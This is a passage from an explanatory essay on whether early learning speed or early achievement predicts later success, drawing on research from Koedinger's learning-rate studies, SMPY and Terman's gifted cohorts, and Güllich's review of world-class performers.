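The gain is the first-grade score minus the start, so the same equation can be written as

later score = (a − b) · start + b · first-grade score

Once the starting score is in the equation, adding either the gain or the first-grade score gives the same predictions. Speed adds something beyond the current level only if b, the weight on the gain, is larger than a, the weight on the starting score. In that case, if two children have the same first-grade score, the one who started lower will tend to do better later. Researchers usually compare predictors in standard deviations, but that doesn't show whether b is larger than a, because gains and starting scores vary by different amounts.

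Gains are also noisy, since each is the difference between two imperfect test scores. If the standard deviation is 5 points for children's true gains and 7 points for the random error in each test, only about a fifth of the variation in measured gains reflects true differences between children. A true correlation of 0.6 between early gain and later achievement would then be measured as 0.27. A weak correlation may therefore mean that researchers measured speed badly.

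*The Role of Mediators in the Development of Longitudinal Mathematics Achievement Associations* (Watts, Duncan and colleagues, 2015) examined how early leads persist among 1,362 children. Children who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics in first grade scored, on average, 0.36 standard deviations higher at age 15, after adjustment for cognitive skills, reading and background. Later developments accounted for 39% of this link, mainly children's confidence in mathematics, placement in gifted programmes, and knowledge of fractions and division. If a high early score gets a child into a better class, the score predicts later achievement partly because of how schools respond to it.

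Bailey and colleagues (2014) suggest instead that stable traits and circumstances may raise scores at every age. They note that the correlation between early and later mathematics scores doesn't clearly weaken as the time between tests grows. If each year's skill affected only the next year's, and scores one year apart had a correlation of 0.8, the correlation would fall to 0.33 after five years and 0.17 after eight. A stable influence, such as general ability or a supportive home, would keep it roughly level. When Bailey's team fitted a model with both kinds of influence, the stable influence was considerably larger than that of earlier skill.

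Their objection matters most to anyone who hopes to raise achievement at 15 by speeding up mathematics at five. It matters less for prediction, since a fast start can be a useful sign of a stable advantage even if it doesn't cause later achievement. But if that advantage comes from a child's circumstances, the prediction may fail when those circumstances change.

### Different starts, similar speeds

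Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, looked for fast learners and concluded that there were hardly any. They analysed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students using tutoring programs, online courses and educational games, in 27 datasets covering mathematics, science and languages. The programs corrected mistakes immediately and offered explanations. Researchers had divided each course into small skills, such as multiplying before subtracting, so the team could count how often each student had practised each skill.

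Their model works with log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a right answer. A probability of 50% is 0 in log odds, 65% is 0.62 and 80% is 1.39. For student i and skill k,

log odds = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) · T

where T is the number of times the student has already practised the skill. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of an overall average, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill. The second is learning speed, made up in the same way. The model therefore draws a straight line for each student on each skill.

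The table gives Koedinger and colleagues' medians across the datasets. The left half compares students who start at different levels but learn at the average speed, and the right half compares students who start at the average level but learn at different speeds.

| Percentile | Starting level | Attempts to reach 80% | Gain from one attempt | Attempts to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 55% | 13.1 | 1.7 points | 7.9 |
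| 50th | 66% | 6.5 | 2.3 points | 7.3 |
| 75th | 75% | 3.7 | 2.6 points | 6.9 |

Students who start low need more than three times as many attempts as students who start high, whereas slow learners need only about one more attempt than fast learners. If this is right, when one pupil is ahead of another after a few exercises, the gap mostly reflects where they started, and learning speeds differ too little for early speed to predict much.

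Students did learn at different speeds. In 21 of the 27 datasets, a model that gave each student their own learning speed fitted better, by one standard criterion, than a model that did not. The differences were also larger in languages than in mathematics or science, which may be part of the reason Zerr's word learners varied so much.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, confirmed it with more than 15,000 users of MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program made by their employer. In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025), the starting level of chemistry students was 54% at the 25th percentile and 69% at the 75th, but their learning curves were nearly parallel. Both studies used the same type of model, so they would share any weakness in it.

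### How much the result depends on the model

Whether learners' speeds count as similar depends on the comparison. In *Critique of Paper*, Justin Skycak argues that the speeds differ more than Koedinger and colleagues' language suggests. In their table, the faster learner gains 2.6 points per attempt, about 50% more than the slower learner's 1.7. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles is 0.018 log odds per attempt in speed and 0.83 log odds in starting level. After seven attempts, the difference in speed has added 0.13 log odds, or 15% of the difference in starting level. If these rates stayed constant, it would take about 46 attempts to add as much as the difference in starting level. Small differences in speed therefore hardly affect one skill but could matter over a long education.

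Skycak also points out that the model's measure of learning speed leaves out what students learn from the initial lecture or reading. Two students might start out knowing nothing about a topic. After the same lecture, one can solve 75% of the problems and the other 55%, and both then improve equally with practice. The model gives them the same learning speed and different starting levels, although the first learned more from the lecture. Koedinger and colleagues attribute differences in starting level to earlier experience, such as discussing fractions at home while making pancakes. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from Skycak's.

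Lee, Klotz and colleagues found a further problem when they refitted the model to 26 of the 27 datasets in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026). The model fits one straight line to each record, but some students had practised a skill a handful of times and others several hundred. Learning usually slows down with practice, so a longer record gives a flatter line.

Suppose one student gains 2 log odds over the first ten attempts, another gains 1, and neither improves after that. Lines fitted to the first ten attempts have slopes of 0.2 and 0.1, while lines fitted to 100 attempts have slopes of about 0.006 and 0.003. The first student's slope is still twice the second's, but the absolute difference, on which Koedinger and colleagues based their conclusion, has shrunk from 0.1 to about 0.003.

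When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning speed rose in 18 of the 20 datasets they could compare, by a median of 118%. The spread in starting level barely changed. A very rough calculation from their medians suggests that a student one standard deviation above the average speed learns about 1.8 times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it when all the data are used, and about 2.5 times as fast when only the first ten attempts are used.

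Lee and colleagues regard how much students differ in learning speed as an open question. Their estimates also depend on a choice of data, and the tutoring programs often stop giving a student exercises once the student succeeds. Koedinger's finding that students start at very different levels held up in the reanalysis, but the finding that they learn at nearly the same speed is much less certain.

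Neither version measures a ceiling, because the model assumes that any student with a positive slope approaches 100% on every skill. Koedinger and colleagues nevertheless write that, with good conditions and enough practice, a learner will master advanced calculus. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger tells learners that "you will make just as much progress as anyone else" with persistence. That may be true, but the model can't test it because it gives everyone the same ceiling.

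### Different abilities early and late

Early performance can also be a poor guide to later performance because the two depend on different abilities. In a 1954 experiment by Edwin Fleishman and Walter Hempel, US Air Force trainees moved a stick and rudder pedals to match patterns of lights, and also took separate tests of many abilities. At first, spatial and mechanical understanding contributed a good deal to their scores on the control task. After long practice, these abilities mattered less, while coordination and speed of movement mattered more.

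Their 1955 experiment, in which trainees flicked switches in response to coloured lights, showed a similar shift from spatial and verbal ability towards reaction time and speed of movement. In both experiments, a growing part of performance was specific to the task and unrelated to the ability tests.

Phillip Ackerman (1988) proposed an explanation in which performance depends on different abilities as learning progresses. Beginners have to understand the instructions and work out what to do, so general reasoning matters most. As they develop routines, how quickly they compare and recognise things matters more. Once the routines are automatic, performance depends mainly on how fast and accurately they can move. Ackerman expected this sequence in consistent tasks, such as typing, but thought reasoning should remain important in tasks that keep presenting new problems.

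A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken prediction. Suppose reasoning and dexterity are unrelated, and that

early score = 0.8 · reasoning + 0.2 · dexterity

late score = 0.2 · reasoning + 0.8 · dexterity

with both abilities measured in standard deviations from the average. The correlation between early and late scores is then only 0.47, even though the two abilities determine both scores completely. A person one standard deviation above average in reasoning and one below in dexterity starts at +0.6 and ends at −0.6. A person with the opposite strengths starts at −0.6 and ends at +0.6, so their learning curves cross.

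Psychologists have argued about the statistical methods Fleishman and Hempel used to identify the abilities. But rankings change with practice, as they did among the naval students described in the first section, and one plausible reason is that different abilities start to matter. A selector who wants good typists in a year's time might do better to test finger speed than to hire whoever types best after the first lesson.

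### Quick gains that fade

*Learning Versus Performance* (Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, 2015) reviews evidence that performance during practice is an unreliable guide to lasting learning. Under some practice conditions, people improve quickly but soon forget most of what they learned. Other conditions slow practice and produce more errors, but people remember more weeks later.

In a small study by Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007), the group that did better during practice did worse on a test a week later. College students learned formulas for the volumes of four unusual solids. One group practised in blocks, solving all the problems about one solid before moving to the next. The other group solved the same problems in mixed order. During practice, the blocked group got 89% right and the mixed group 60%. On the later test, the blocked group got 20% right and the mixed group 63%.

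Blocked practice is easier because students know which formula to use before they read the problem. Mixed practice also makes them work out which formula fits, as they must on the test. Someone who judged the two methods only by how well students did during practice would have chosen the one that led to lower test scores.

Spreading practice over time has a similar effect. In Stafford and Dewar's data, players who took more than a day over their first ten plays had slightly higher best scores on plays 11 to 15 than players who finished the first ten within a day (47,264 compared with 44,050). The players who took longer practised less and improved less per day. But players chose their own schedules, so the difference in scores may partly reflect differences between the players.

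At first sight, these experiments contradict Zerr's finding that fast learners remember more. Kathleen McDermott and Christopher Zerr discuss the discrepancy in *Individual Differences in Learning Efficiency* (2019). The experiments compare methods, and the slower method tends to produce better retention. Zerr's study compares people who used the same method, and the slower people tended to remember less. Both can be true, as in this invented example:

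| Learner and method | Score at the end of practice | Score a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Quick learner, blocked | 95% | 40% |
| Quick learner, mixed | 75% | 70% |
| Slow learner, blocked | 80% | 20% |
| Slow learner, mixed | 55% | 50% |

The quick learner remembers more than the slow learner with either method, and both remember more after mixed practice. But if only the quick learner's teacher mixes the problems, the slow learner will score higher at the end of practice, 80% to 75%, but far lower a week later. Comparing two pupils' early progress is therefore informative only if they practised in the same way, and a test after a delay is a better check than another one at the end of the lesson.

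## Gifted children followed into adulthood

In a prospective study, researchers choose the children first and measure them again as adults. A study that starts from successful adults and looks back leaves out promising children who did not go on to succeed. Studies of that kind have led some researchers to claim that the most successful adults progressed slowly at first, a claim the next section examines. The two best-known prospective studies of gifted children began in the United States, fifty years apart.

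### Terman and the laureates he turned away

In 1921, the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began a study that used IQ tests to find 1,528 young people in roughly the top 1% and followed them for decades. Most graduated from college, at a time when fewer than one American in ten did. But as a feature in Nature (2016) recounts, the group produced only a few esteemed scientists, to Terman's disappointment, and two children he had tested and rejected later won Nobel Prizes in physics. One was William Shockley, co-inventor of the transistor, whose IQ score of 129 was too low. The other was Luis Alvarez, who took the test at about age ten and had a doctorate by 25, according to Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think*.

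The story is weaker evidence against IQ tests than it sounds. A score of 129 is still in roughly the top 3%. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) blame low base rates and the high cut-off for Terman's failure to find future laureates. Suppose, for illustration, that each child Terman selected had one chance in 10,000 of winning a Nobel Prize, and that every other child had one chance in 100,000. Even with this tenfold advantage, a group of 1,528 selected children would contain no laureate 86% of the time, while 200,000 other children would produce two on average.

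Terman also affected the lives he was studying. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000) describes Edward Dmytryk, a 14-year-old who had run away from a violent father. Terman wrote to the juvenile authorities on the boy's behalf, and Dmytryk grew up to direct Hollywood films. Terman's help may therefore explain some of the later success that high scores appeared to predict.

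### A college entrance exam at thirteen

The psychologist Julian Stanley suspected that Terman would have identified Shockley and Alvarez with a test of quantitative reasoning. In 1971 Stanley launched the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which gave the SAT to able children by the age of 13. The SAT is an American college entrance exam meant for 17- and 18-year-olds. A test for the children's own age would have been too easy to separate the able from the exceptional.

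*When Less Is More* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2012) describes the first three cohorts. A child qualified by reaching either of the two cut-offs, on a scale with a maximum of 800.

| Years of testing | Participants | Mathematics cut-off | Verbal cut-off | Rarity for their age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 2,188 | 390 | 370 | 1 in 100 |
| 1976–1979 | 778 | 500 | 430 | 1 in 200 |
| 1980–1983 | 501 | 700 | 630 | 1 in 10,000 |

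The study later added another cohort of children and a group of science graduate students recruited as adults. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) report in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that the five cohorts have more than 5,000 members in total.

The next table compares three groups. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports a survey of 1,650 people from the two 1970s cohorts when they were about 50. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) provides the figures for 320 members of the third cohort. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) describes a replication with 259 people who had equally rare scores in a separate talent search at Duke University.

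| Achievement | Top 1%, by about 50 | Top 1 in 10,000 (SMPY), by 38 | Top 1 in 10,000 (Duke), by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 33% | 44% | 37% |
| Refereed publication | 25% | 24% | 39% |
| Patent | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research university | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |

In the general population, fewer than 2% of people have a doctorate and about 1% have a patent. The 44% includes medical and law degrees, so the comparison isn't exact, but a different definition would not account for such a large gap. Non-response doesn't explain the gap either. About 28% of the 1970s cohorts didn't answer the survey, and even if none of those people had a doctorate, the rate would still be about 24%.

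A high score at 13 is therefore a strong sign of unusual achievement later. The advantage of the top 1 in 10,000 over the top 1% is less clear. SMPY's own group did much better than the top 1% on three of the four measures, despite being more than ten years younger. The Duke group was well ahead only on publications, but its members were also younger, so some may have caught up on patents and tenure since.

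### Does more ability stop mattering?

According to the threshold hypothesis, ability above some fairly high level makes no further difference to achievement. Terman's study seems to support this, since Nautilus reports that intelligence did not distinguish his successful subjects from the unsuccessful ones. Lubinski and Benbow reply in their 2021 review that such studies couldn't have detected a difference. Detecting one takes a test hard enough to separate people within the top 1%, a large sample, rare achievements to count, and enough years for people to achieve them. The top 1%, which starts at an IQ of about 135, also contains over a third of the full range of ability.

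To test the ability threshold hypothesis, researchers divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1%, into four groups by their combined SAT score at 13. More than 25 years later, people in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent or an income in the national top 5%. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) examined doctorates, income, patents and tenure at leading universities among 1,975 people. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists that paper and four others under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified".

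The results are strong evidence against a threshold at or below the top 1%, but they are less useful for predicting what an individual will achieve. Among SMPY participants in the top 1 in 10,000, 85% had no patent by age 38 and more than half had no doctorate. Lubinski and Benbow also describe a follow-up of 677 precocious children, of whom 12% had become eminent in their careers by age 50. Researchers first assessed another group, 605 students from leading science graduate programmes, at age 25, and 20% of them became eminent scientists. The definitions of eminence weren't identical, but selection at 25 unsurprisingly worked better, because by then people had chosen a field and shown that they could do well in it.

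### Skipped grades and family advantages

SMPY aimed to help gifted children as well as observe them. According to a reader's comment on Stewart-Williams' *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, the writer Erik Hoel objects that 95% of the top 1 in 10,000 had some form of academic acceleration, such as skipping a grade or taking courses early. If acceleration improves careers, it partly explains the high rates of doctorates and patents.

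Park and colleagues estimated the effect of grade skipping, one kind of acceleration, by comparing 363 participants who skipped a grade after the age-13 test with 657 who didn't. They matched the two groups on sex, earlier grade skipping, test scores, interests, and parents' education and occupations.

| Achievement | Skipped a grade | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 32.0% | 20.1% |
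| Doctorate in science, engineering or mathematics | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| Publication in those fields | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Patent | 8.5% | 5.2% |

Even if skipping a grade caused all of these differences, they are too small to explain the gap between the participants and the general population, since the controls also did far better than average. But the differences may have another cause. Park and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor would be enough to explain the statistically significant effects if it raised the odds of skipping a grade by 11% to 34%, depending on the outcome. For example, an ambitious child might push to skip a grade and also work harder at age 30.

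Hoel's objection is weaker for comparisons among the participants. If nearly everyone in a group had acceleration, simply having it can't explain who did best, but how much they had could. The amount could also explain part of the difference between the highest and lowest quarters of the top 1%, if higher scorers had more acceleration.

Family resources are harder to rule out as an explanation. Educated parents can raise a child's score at 13 and also pay for graduate school at 23. Bailey's objection about early mathematics scores applies here too, and matching on parents' occupations only partly addresses it.

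### Achievement is not a ceiling

A person's number of patents also depends on what they chose to do, so a study that looked only at patents would count someone who published literary work instead as a failure. Researchers gave 563 of the SMPY participants tests of spatial ability as well as the SAT. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Their two SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which kind of work they had produced, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. Those with literary publications had tended to be stronger verbally than spatially at 13, while the reverse was true of those with patents.

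Girls who skipped a grade were less likely than their matched controls to get a science doctorate but more likely to get some other doctorate, often in medicine or law. In a study that counted only scientific achievements, skipping a grade would have appeared to hold them back.

People also differ in how much they want to work. In the 1970s cohorts, men reported working an average of 51 hours a week over the previous 15 years, and women 40. Asked about their ideal job, 30% of the women and 7% of the men were unwilling to work 40 or more hours a week. Adult achievement therefore doesn't measure how good these people could have become, and at most gives a lower bound for those who tried.

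### Most high scorers lose their rank

Lohman and Korb (2006) report in *Gifted Today but Not Tomorrow?* that most children who score in the top few percentiles in one grade don't stay there for more than a year or two. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones when the two sets of scores are imperfectly correlated.

If both scores are in standard deviations from the average and follow a joint normal distribution, the expected later score is the correlation multiplied by the earlier score. For a child two standard deviations above average, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two tests, that gives

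0.7 × 2 = 1.4

On an IQ scale, a child who scores 130 the first time should expect to score about 121 the second, with only a 20% chance of scoring 130 or more again. Many children in the group that scores at least 130 score well above it, so their chances are better, but only about a third of the whole group would reach 130 again. The total number of children scoring at least 130 stays the same, so about two-thirds of the later high scorers had scored below 130 the first time.

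Lohman and Korb name several causes for the fall in scores. One is measurement error, since a child with a very high score has probably had some luck. If two tests taken a week apart correlate at 0.9, a score of 2 would be expected to fall to 1.8 straight away. The further fall to 1.4 reflects real change relative to other children, though the child may not have become worse at anything. Some children grow faster than others at different ages, tests for older children cover different material, and the group used to set the norms may also change.

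How well a child's test score predicts later scores depends heavily on the age at first testing. *Developmental Changes in High Cognitive Ability Children* cites Scottish surveys in which scores at 11 had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.78 with scores after 70. PsyPost's *Most children identified as gifted at age 7 do not maintain high cognitive ability by adolescence*, which covers the same paper's study of British twins, notes that scores are much less stable in early childhood. One online summary of the paper reports that only 16% of the children with IQs of at least 115 at seven still scored that high at 21. That figure is doubtful because about 16% of all people score at least 115, so it would mean that a high score at seven did not make a high score at 21 any more likely. If scores at the two ages had a correlation of 0.5, 39% of the high scorers would still score at least 115. The summary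 also reports that family background and genetic measures predicted which children's scores would rise.

Schools that select very young children should therefore expect their pupils' average IQ to fall considerably by adulthood. The writer Gwern uses this to explain why Hunter College Elementary School in New York, whose pupils had an average IQ of 157, produced so few eminent adults. Gwern estimates that their average would have fallen to about 133, which implies a correlation of about 0.58 between childhood and adult IQ. Most of these adults would still have been very able, but a group of a few hundred people at that level would rarely include anyone famous.

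SMPY tested children at a later age, but regression to the mean applies to them too. A child exactly at the 1-in-10,000 cutoff is 3.7 standard deviations above average. If the Scottish correlation of about 0.75 holds at such extremes, that child's expected adult score is 2.8 standard deviations above average, a level that about 1 in 400 people reach. This may help explain why the Duke group looked so similar to the top 1%.

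### When early output signals a whole career

The psychologist Dean Simonton has a theory of why early achievement might predict later achievement. As Hambrick (1998) summarises it, the model has four parameters, one of which is a person's initial creative potential. The others are the age at which the career starts, the rate at which the person turns potential into ideas, and the rate at which they turn ideas into finished work. Output t years into a career is

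p(t) = m · ab/(b − a) · (e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

where m is the initial potential, a is the rate of having ideas and b is the rate of finishing them. Potential is measured in works, so m is also the total the person would produce in an unlimited career. Simonton often uses a = 0.04 and b = 0.05, which puts the most productive year about 22 years into the career.

In the model, the two rates depend mainly on the field, and potential varies between people. Two creators in the same field therefore have curves of the same shape but different heights:

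| Years into career | Works so far, m = 100 | Works so far, m = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 22 |
| 20 | 22 | 67 |
| 40 | 53 | 160 |

Both creators turn the same share of their potential into work each year. The second has three times the potential, so he or she is always three times as productive, and early output reveals total potential. They are like two exponential learners with the same speed constant and different ceilings.

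With so few works to count, the signal is noisy. If output varies randomly around these averages (following a Poisson distribution), there is about a 9% chance that the less productive creator will have at least as many works as the other after five years. The chance rises to 40% if the potentials are 100 and 150 instead.

Simonton also assumes that each work has about the same chance of becoming a hit. If so, people who produce more should have their first hit earlier, their last hit later, and more hits in total. In *Emergence and realization of genius*, Simonton (1991) tested such predictions on 120 classical composers and found that the model accounted for how eminence, lifetime output and the ages of first and last hits were related. But all 120 were successful enough to enter the historical record, so the study can't show how many early starters failed to.

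Early output could also cause later output even if everyone began with equal potential, because early success brings commissions, grants and good jobs that make further work easier. This effect is difficult to separate from differences in initial potential, which nobody can measure directly. Output is also an imperfect guide to importance. Hambrick gives the example of Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, who published only eight papers.

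### A high score and fast learning

Lubinski and Benbow recommend acceleration for students who learn abstract material rapidly, but SMPY selected its participants by the level they had reached at 13. Level and speed are related, because a 13-year-old who reasons like a 17-year-old has improved at a faster average rate since birth than most people. But the score doesn't show how much teaching that took. If a child who had two years of private algebra lessons and a child who had only ordinary schooling both scored 600, the study would treat them as equals.

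Park and colleagues compared the grade skippers with people who had similar scores at 13 but then moved through school more slowly. This comparison is the closest thing here to a test of pace. In the 1972 cohort, the skippers who published in science first did so at a median age of 25.2, compared with 28 for the controls. In the 1980 cohort the gap was only 0.3 years, possibly because other ways to accelerate had become more common. But families and schools help decide whether a child skips a grade, so skipping isn't a clean measure of how fast the child learns.

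A direct test would give children the same new material and the same hours of teaching, measure them before and after, and follow them for decades. It would then compare adults who had started at the same level but learned at different speeds. Neither Terman nor SMPY selected children this way, so their results are much stronger evidence that early level predicts adult achievement than that early speed does.

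## World-class adults and the dispute over slow early progress

Even large studies of gifted children include very few people who reach the very top of a field, so researchers studying how the world's best performers developed usually have to start with those adults and look back. In their *Science* review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who were among the best in the world in sport, science, chess, music and other fields. The review attracted a lot of attention because they conclude that the very best progressed more slowly at first than people who ended up just below them.

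The review makes this claim only about world-class performers. It also cites studies of young and less exceptional performers, with 1.14 million participants in total, in which better early performance generally went with better later performance. The dispute is about whether this relationship reverses among the very best performers, and what a reversal would mean.

### The best and the nearly best

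The main comparisons are between two groups of highly successful adults.

| Field | The best | The nearly best | Early difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 508 world-class athletes | 420 national-class athletes | The best had lower results in their teens |
| Physics and chemistry | 330 Nobel laureates | 1,595 nominees who never won | The best ranked lower for citations early on |
| Chess | 15 players who reached the world top 3 | 9 players who reached 4th to 10th | The best were rated 62 points lower at age 14 |

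In these rows, "early" means youth for athletes and chess players, but the scientists' citation records start 28 years before the prize or nomination, when they were already working researchers. In another comparison, 45 German Nobel laureates had been less likely to win a scholarship as students, and took longer to get their first full professorship, than 307 winners of the country's highest science award. A scientist who became a professor late may still have learned quickly as a child.

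In chess, the top-3 players were rated 62 Elo points below the others at age 14, but 48 points above them at their peaks. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a 62-point advantage scores about 59% of the available points.

With only 15 and 9 players, though, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. If the ratings of future top-ten players at 14 have a standard deviation of 120 points (an assumed figure), chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than a fifth of the time. The players also come from different generations. Viswanathan Anand, whom Güllich and colleagues cite as an example of a player who was less remarkable when young, turned 14 in 1983, long before children could practise against strong computers. As a reader commenting on The Common Reader points out, Anand was India's national champion at 16 and a grandmaster at 18, so he was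 slow only by the standards of other future champions.

Güllich and colleagues themselves say that many world-class adults were already ahead of most of their peers when young, and that many practised their own discipline a great deal. But they mostly lacked the very fast early rise typical of young stars.

### Nearly 90% different people

The most widely quoted finding is that early and later top performers are nearly 90% different people. In sport, 82% of juniors who competed internationally never did so as seniors, and 72% of international seniors hadn't done so as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combine two such figures with the formula

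overlap = P / (1 + P(1 − R)/R)

where P is the share of top juniors who become top seniors, and R is the share of top seniors who had been top juniors. The result is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. With P = 0.18 and R = 0.28, the overlap is 12%.

The headline of Sport for Life's *90% of Elite Youth Performers Never Become Elite Adults* treats the 90% figure as a failure rate, but the failure rate for international juniors is 82%. The difference between the two figures comes from seniors who had not been top juniors.

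A small overlap between elite juniors and elite seniors is also compatible with very strong prediction. In a group of 100,000 young athletes that includes 1,000 elite juniors, the percentages above would mean that 180 of the elite juniors become elite seniors. If those 180 make up 28% of all elite seniors, another 463 must come from the other 99,000 athletes. The chance of becoming an elite senior would then be 18% for elite juniors and about 0.5% for everyone else.

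| Group | Become elite seniors | Don't | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 elite juniors | 180 | 820 | 18% |
| 99,000 others | 463 | 98,537 | 0.47% |

The odds of success are 180 to 820 for the elite juniors and 463 to 98,537 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 47. Güllich and colleagues report 49, from seven samples with 1.8 million athletes. They describe elite juniors as 49 times as likely to succeed, but an odds ratio is larger than the ratio of probabilities, which is about 38 in this example. If junior and senior performance are jointly normal, the table implies a correlation of about 0.67 between them, which is stronger than most of the correlations for human learners so far. Most elite seniors come from the athletes who were not elite juniors only because that group is 99 times as large.

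The same holds at the highest levels. Of the athletes who won international medals as juniors or seniors, nearly 90% won at only one of those levels, so just over 10% won at both. This overlap can't be larger than P, the share of early stars who succeed later, so at least one junior medallist in ten must have gone on to win a senior medal. Very few young athletes without a junior medal can have done as well, because there aren't enough senior medals.

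Differences in group size also limit the overlap. According to the review, the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of earners in their mid-thirties are 99% different people. Even if every one of those children became a top earner, the two groups would be 80% different, because the second is five times as large. If test scores and earnings were unrelated, the figure would be just over 99%. The reported figure is therefore close to what chance would produce, although income is a poor measure of skill.

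In chess, 77 players appeared in the world's under-14 top ten between 2001 and 2006, while only 26 appeared in the senior top ten over about nine years. Even if all 26 had been among the 77, only 34% of the under-14 players would have made the senior top ten.

### A late start can look like slow learning

Güllich and colleagues compare early progress across fields using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The best performers progressed more gradually than the nearly best by 0.43 in athletics, 0.41 in science and 0.56 in chess. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a randomly chosen member of the best group would be slower than a randomly chosen member of the nearly best group 61% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

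These numbers come from the ages at which athletes reached their first national and international championships and chess players became grandmasters. Those ages depend on when someone started and how much they practised, as well as on how fast they learned, so the numbers don't measure learning speed in the sense of improvement per unit of experience.

For example, one swimmer might start at 7 and reach the national championships at 14, and another might start at 10 and get there at 15. The second would count as the more gradual performer for getting there at a later age, even though that swimmer needed five years instead of seven.

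World-class athletes may have progressed more slowly at first because they practiced their main sport less. They started it later than national-class athletes and accumulated less practice in it. Güllich and colleagues note that slower early progress went together with less practice in the main sport and more in others. Per hour of practice, the best may therefore have learned just as fast as the nearly best, or faster. Their slower early progress is weak evidence that slow learners reach a higher level, but it still matters to a coach choosing between 14-year-olds, because the coach sees their results at 14.

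### Three explanations for a gradual start

Güllich and colleagues think practice in other disciplines is an important part of the explanation. World-class athletes had on average taken part in two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates had worked or studied in more fields than winners of national awards, and had more serious pursuits outside science. The differences were 0.51 standard deviations among the athletes and 0.58 among the scientists.

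The evidence from music concerns adult careers. Simonton studied 911 operas by 59 famous composers and found that an opera tended to be less successful if its composer had already written many operas of the same genre, and more successful if the composer had written many works across all genres. The finding doesn't show how fast the composers learned as children, and the review gives no figure for early progress in music.

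The review offers three possible reasons why breadth might help.

The *search-and-match hypothesis* is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them. If a person's suitability for different sports varied independently and followed a normal distribution, the best of three sports would suit them 0.85 standard deviations better, on average, than a sport picked at random. They would also start that sport later, so trying several sports could lead to both a late first championship and a high final level.

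According to the *enhanced-learning-capital hypothesis*, varied practice makes people better at learning because they encounter different kinds of problems and teaching and find out which methods work for them. This resembles the result for mixed practice in mathematics, where students made more mistakes at first but remembered more later. If the hypothesis is right, varied practice raises the level a person can reach even in a discipline they would have chosen anyway.

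According to the *limited-risks hypothesis*, a child who trains less intensively in one sport may be less likely to suffer an overuse injury, burn out or get stuck in something they no longer enjoy. If so, more people with high potential would still be competing at 25, even if breadth didn't improve anyone's learning.

These explanations lead to different predictions. Under the search-and-match explanation, the benefit should go mainly to people who switched disciplines. Under the limited-risks explanation, it should appear as differences in who quits. Under the enhanced-learning-capital explanation, among people who stay with the same main sport, those with broader experience should improve faster later on. Güllich and colleagues present all three as starting points for research and do not test them against each other in the review.

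### The selection-bias objection

Critics think the slow start of the very best may need no such explanation, because it could result from a form of *selection bias* called Berkson's paradox. Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* illustrates the paradox with height and jumping ability, which are unrelated in the general population. But a short person who can't jump well seldom gets to play competitive volleyball, so among players the shorter ones tend to be better jumpers. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* hints at the same problem by noting that short players do well in today's NBA, which doesn't mean that being short helps at basketball.

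Michel Nivard applied this argument to the *Science* review. In a passage quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, he argues that early and adult performance can be positively related in the population but negatively related among the elite, as "the mechanical consequence of selection". Alex Dimakis made the same criticism in a post that Andrew Gelman's statistics blog discussed. According to an extract on Bubbles, Dimakis also accused the review of a base-rate fallacy, because many more young people are outside the elite than in it.

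People often misread the 90% figure in the way the base-rate criticism describes, although the review itself explains the point. Whether Berkson's paradox explains the reversal depends on how people got into the samples.

Suppose early and adult performance follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. The table shows how the correlation changes under two ways of choosing an elite.

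| People in the sample | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 1% by adult performance | 0.18 |
| Top 1% by early and adult performance added together | −0.55 |

The second row is an example of *range restriction*. When everyone in a sample is excellent, adult performance varies so little that other influences on early performance obscure any link between the two. Kell and Wai's *Right-Tail Range Restriction* discusses the same problem in research on ability. Some psychologists had concluded from weak correlations among experts that cognitive ability plays no role in developing expertise. Others replied that studying only experts leaves out most of the variation in ability.

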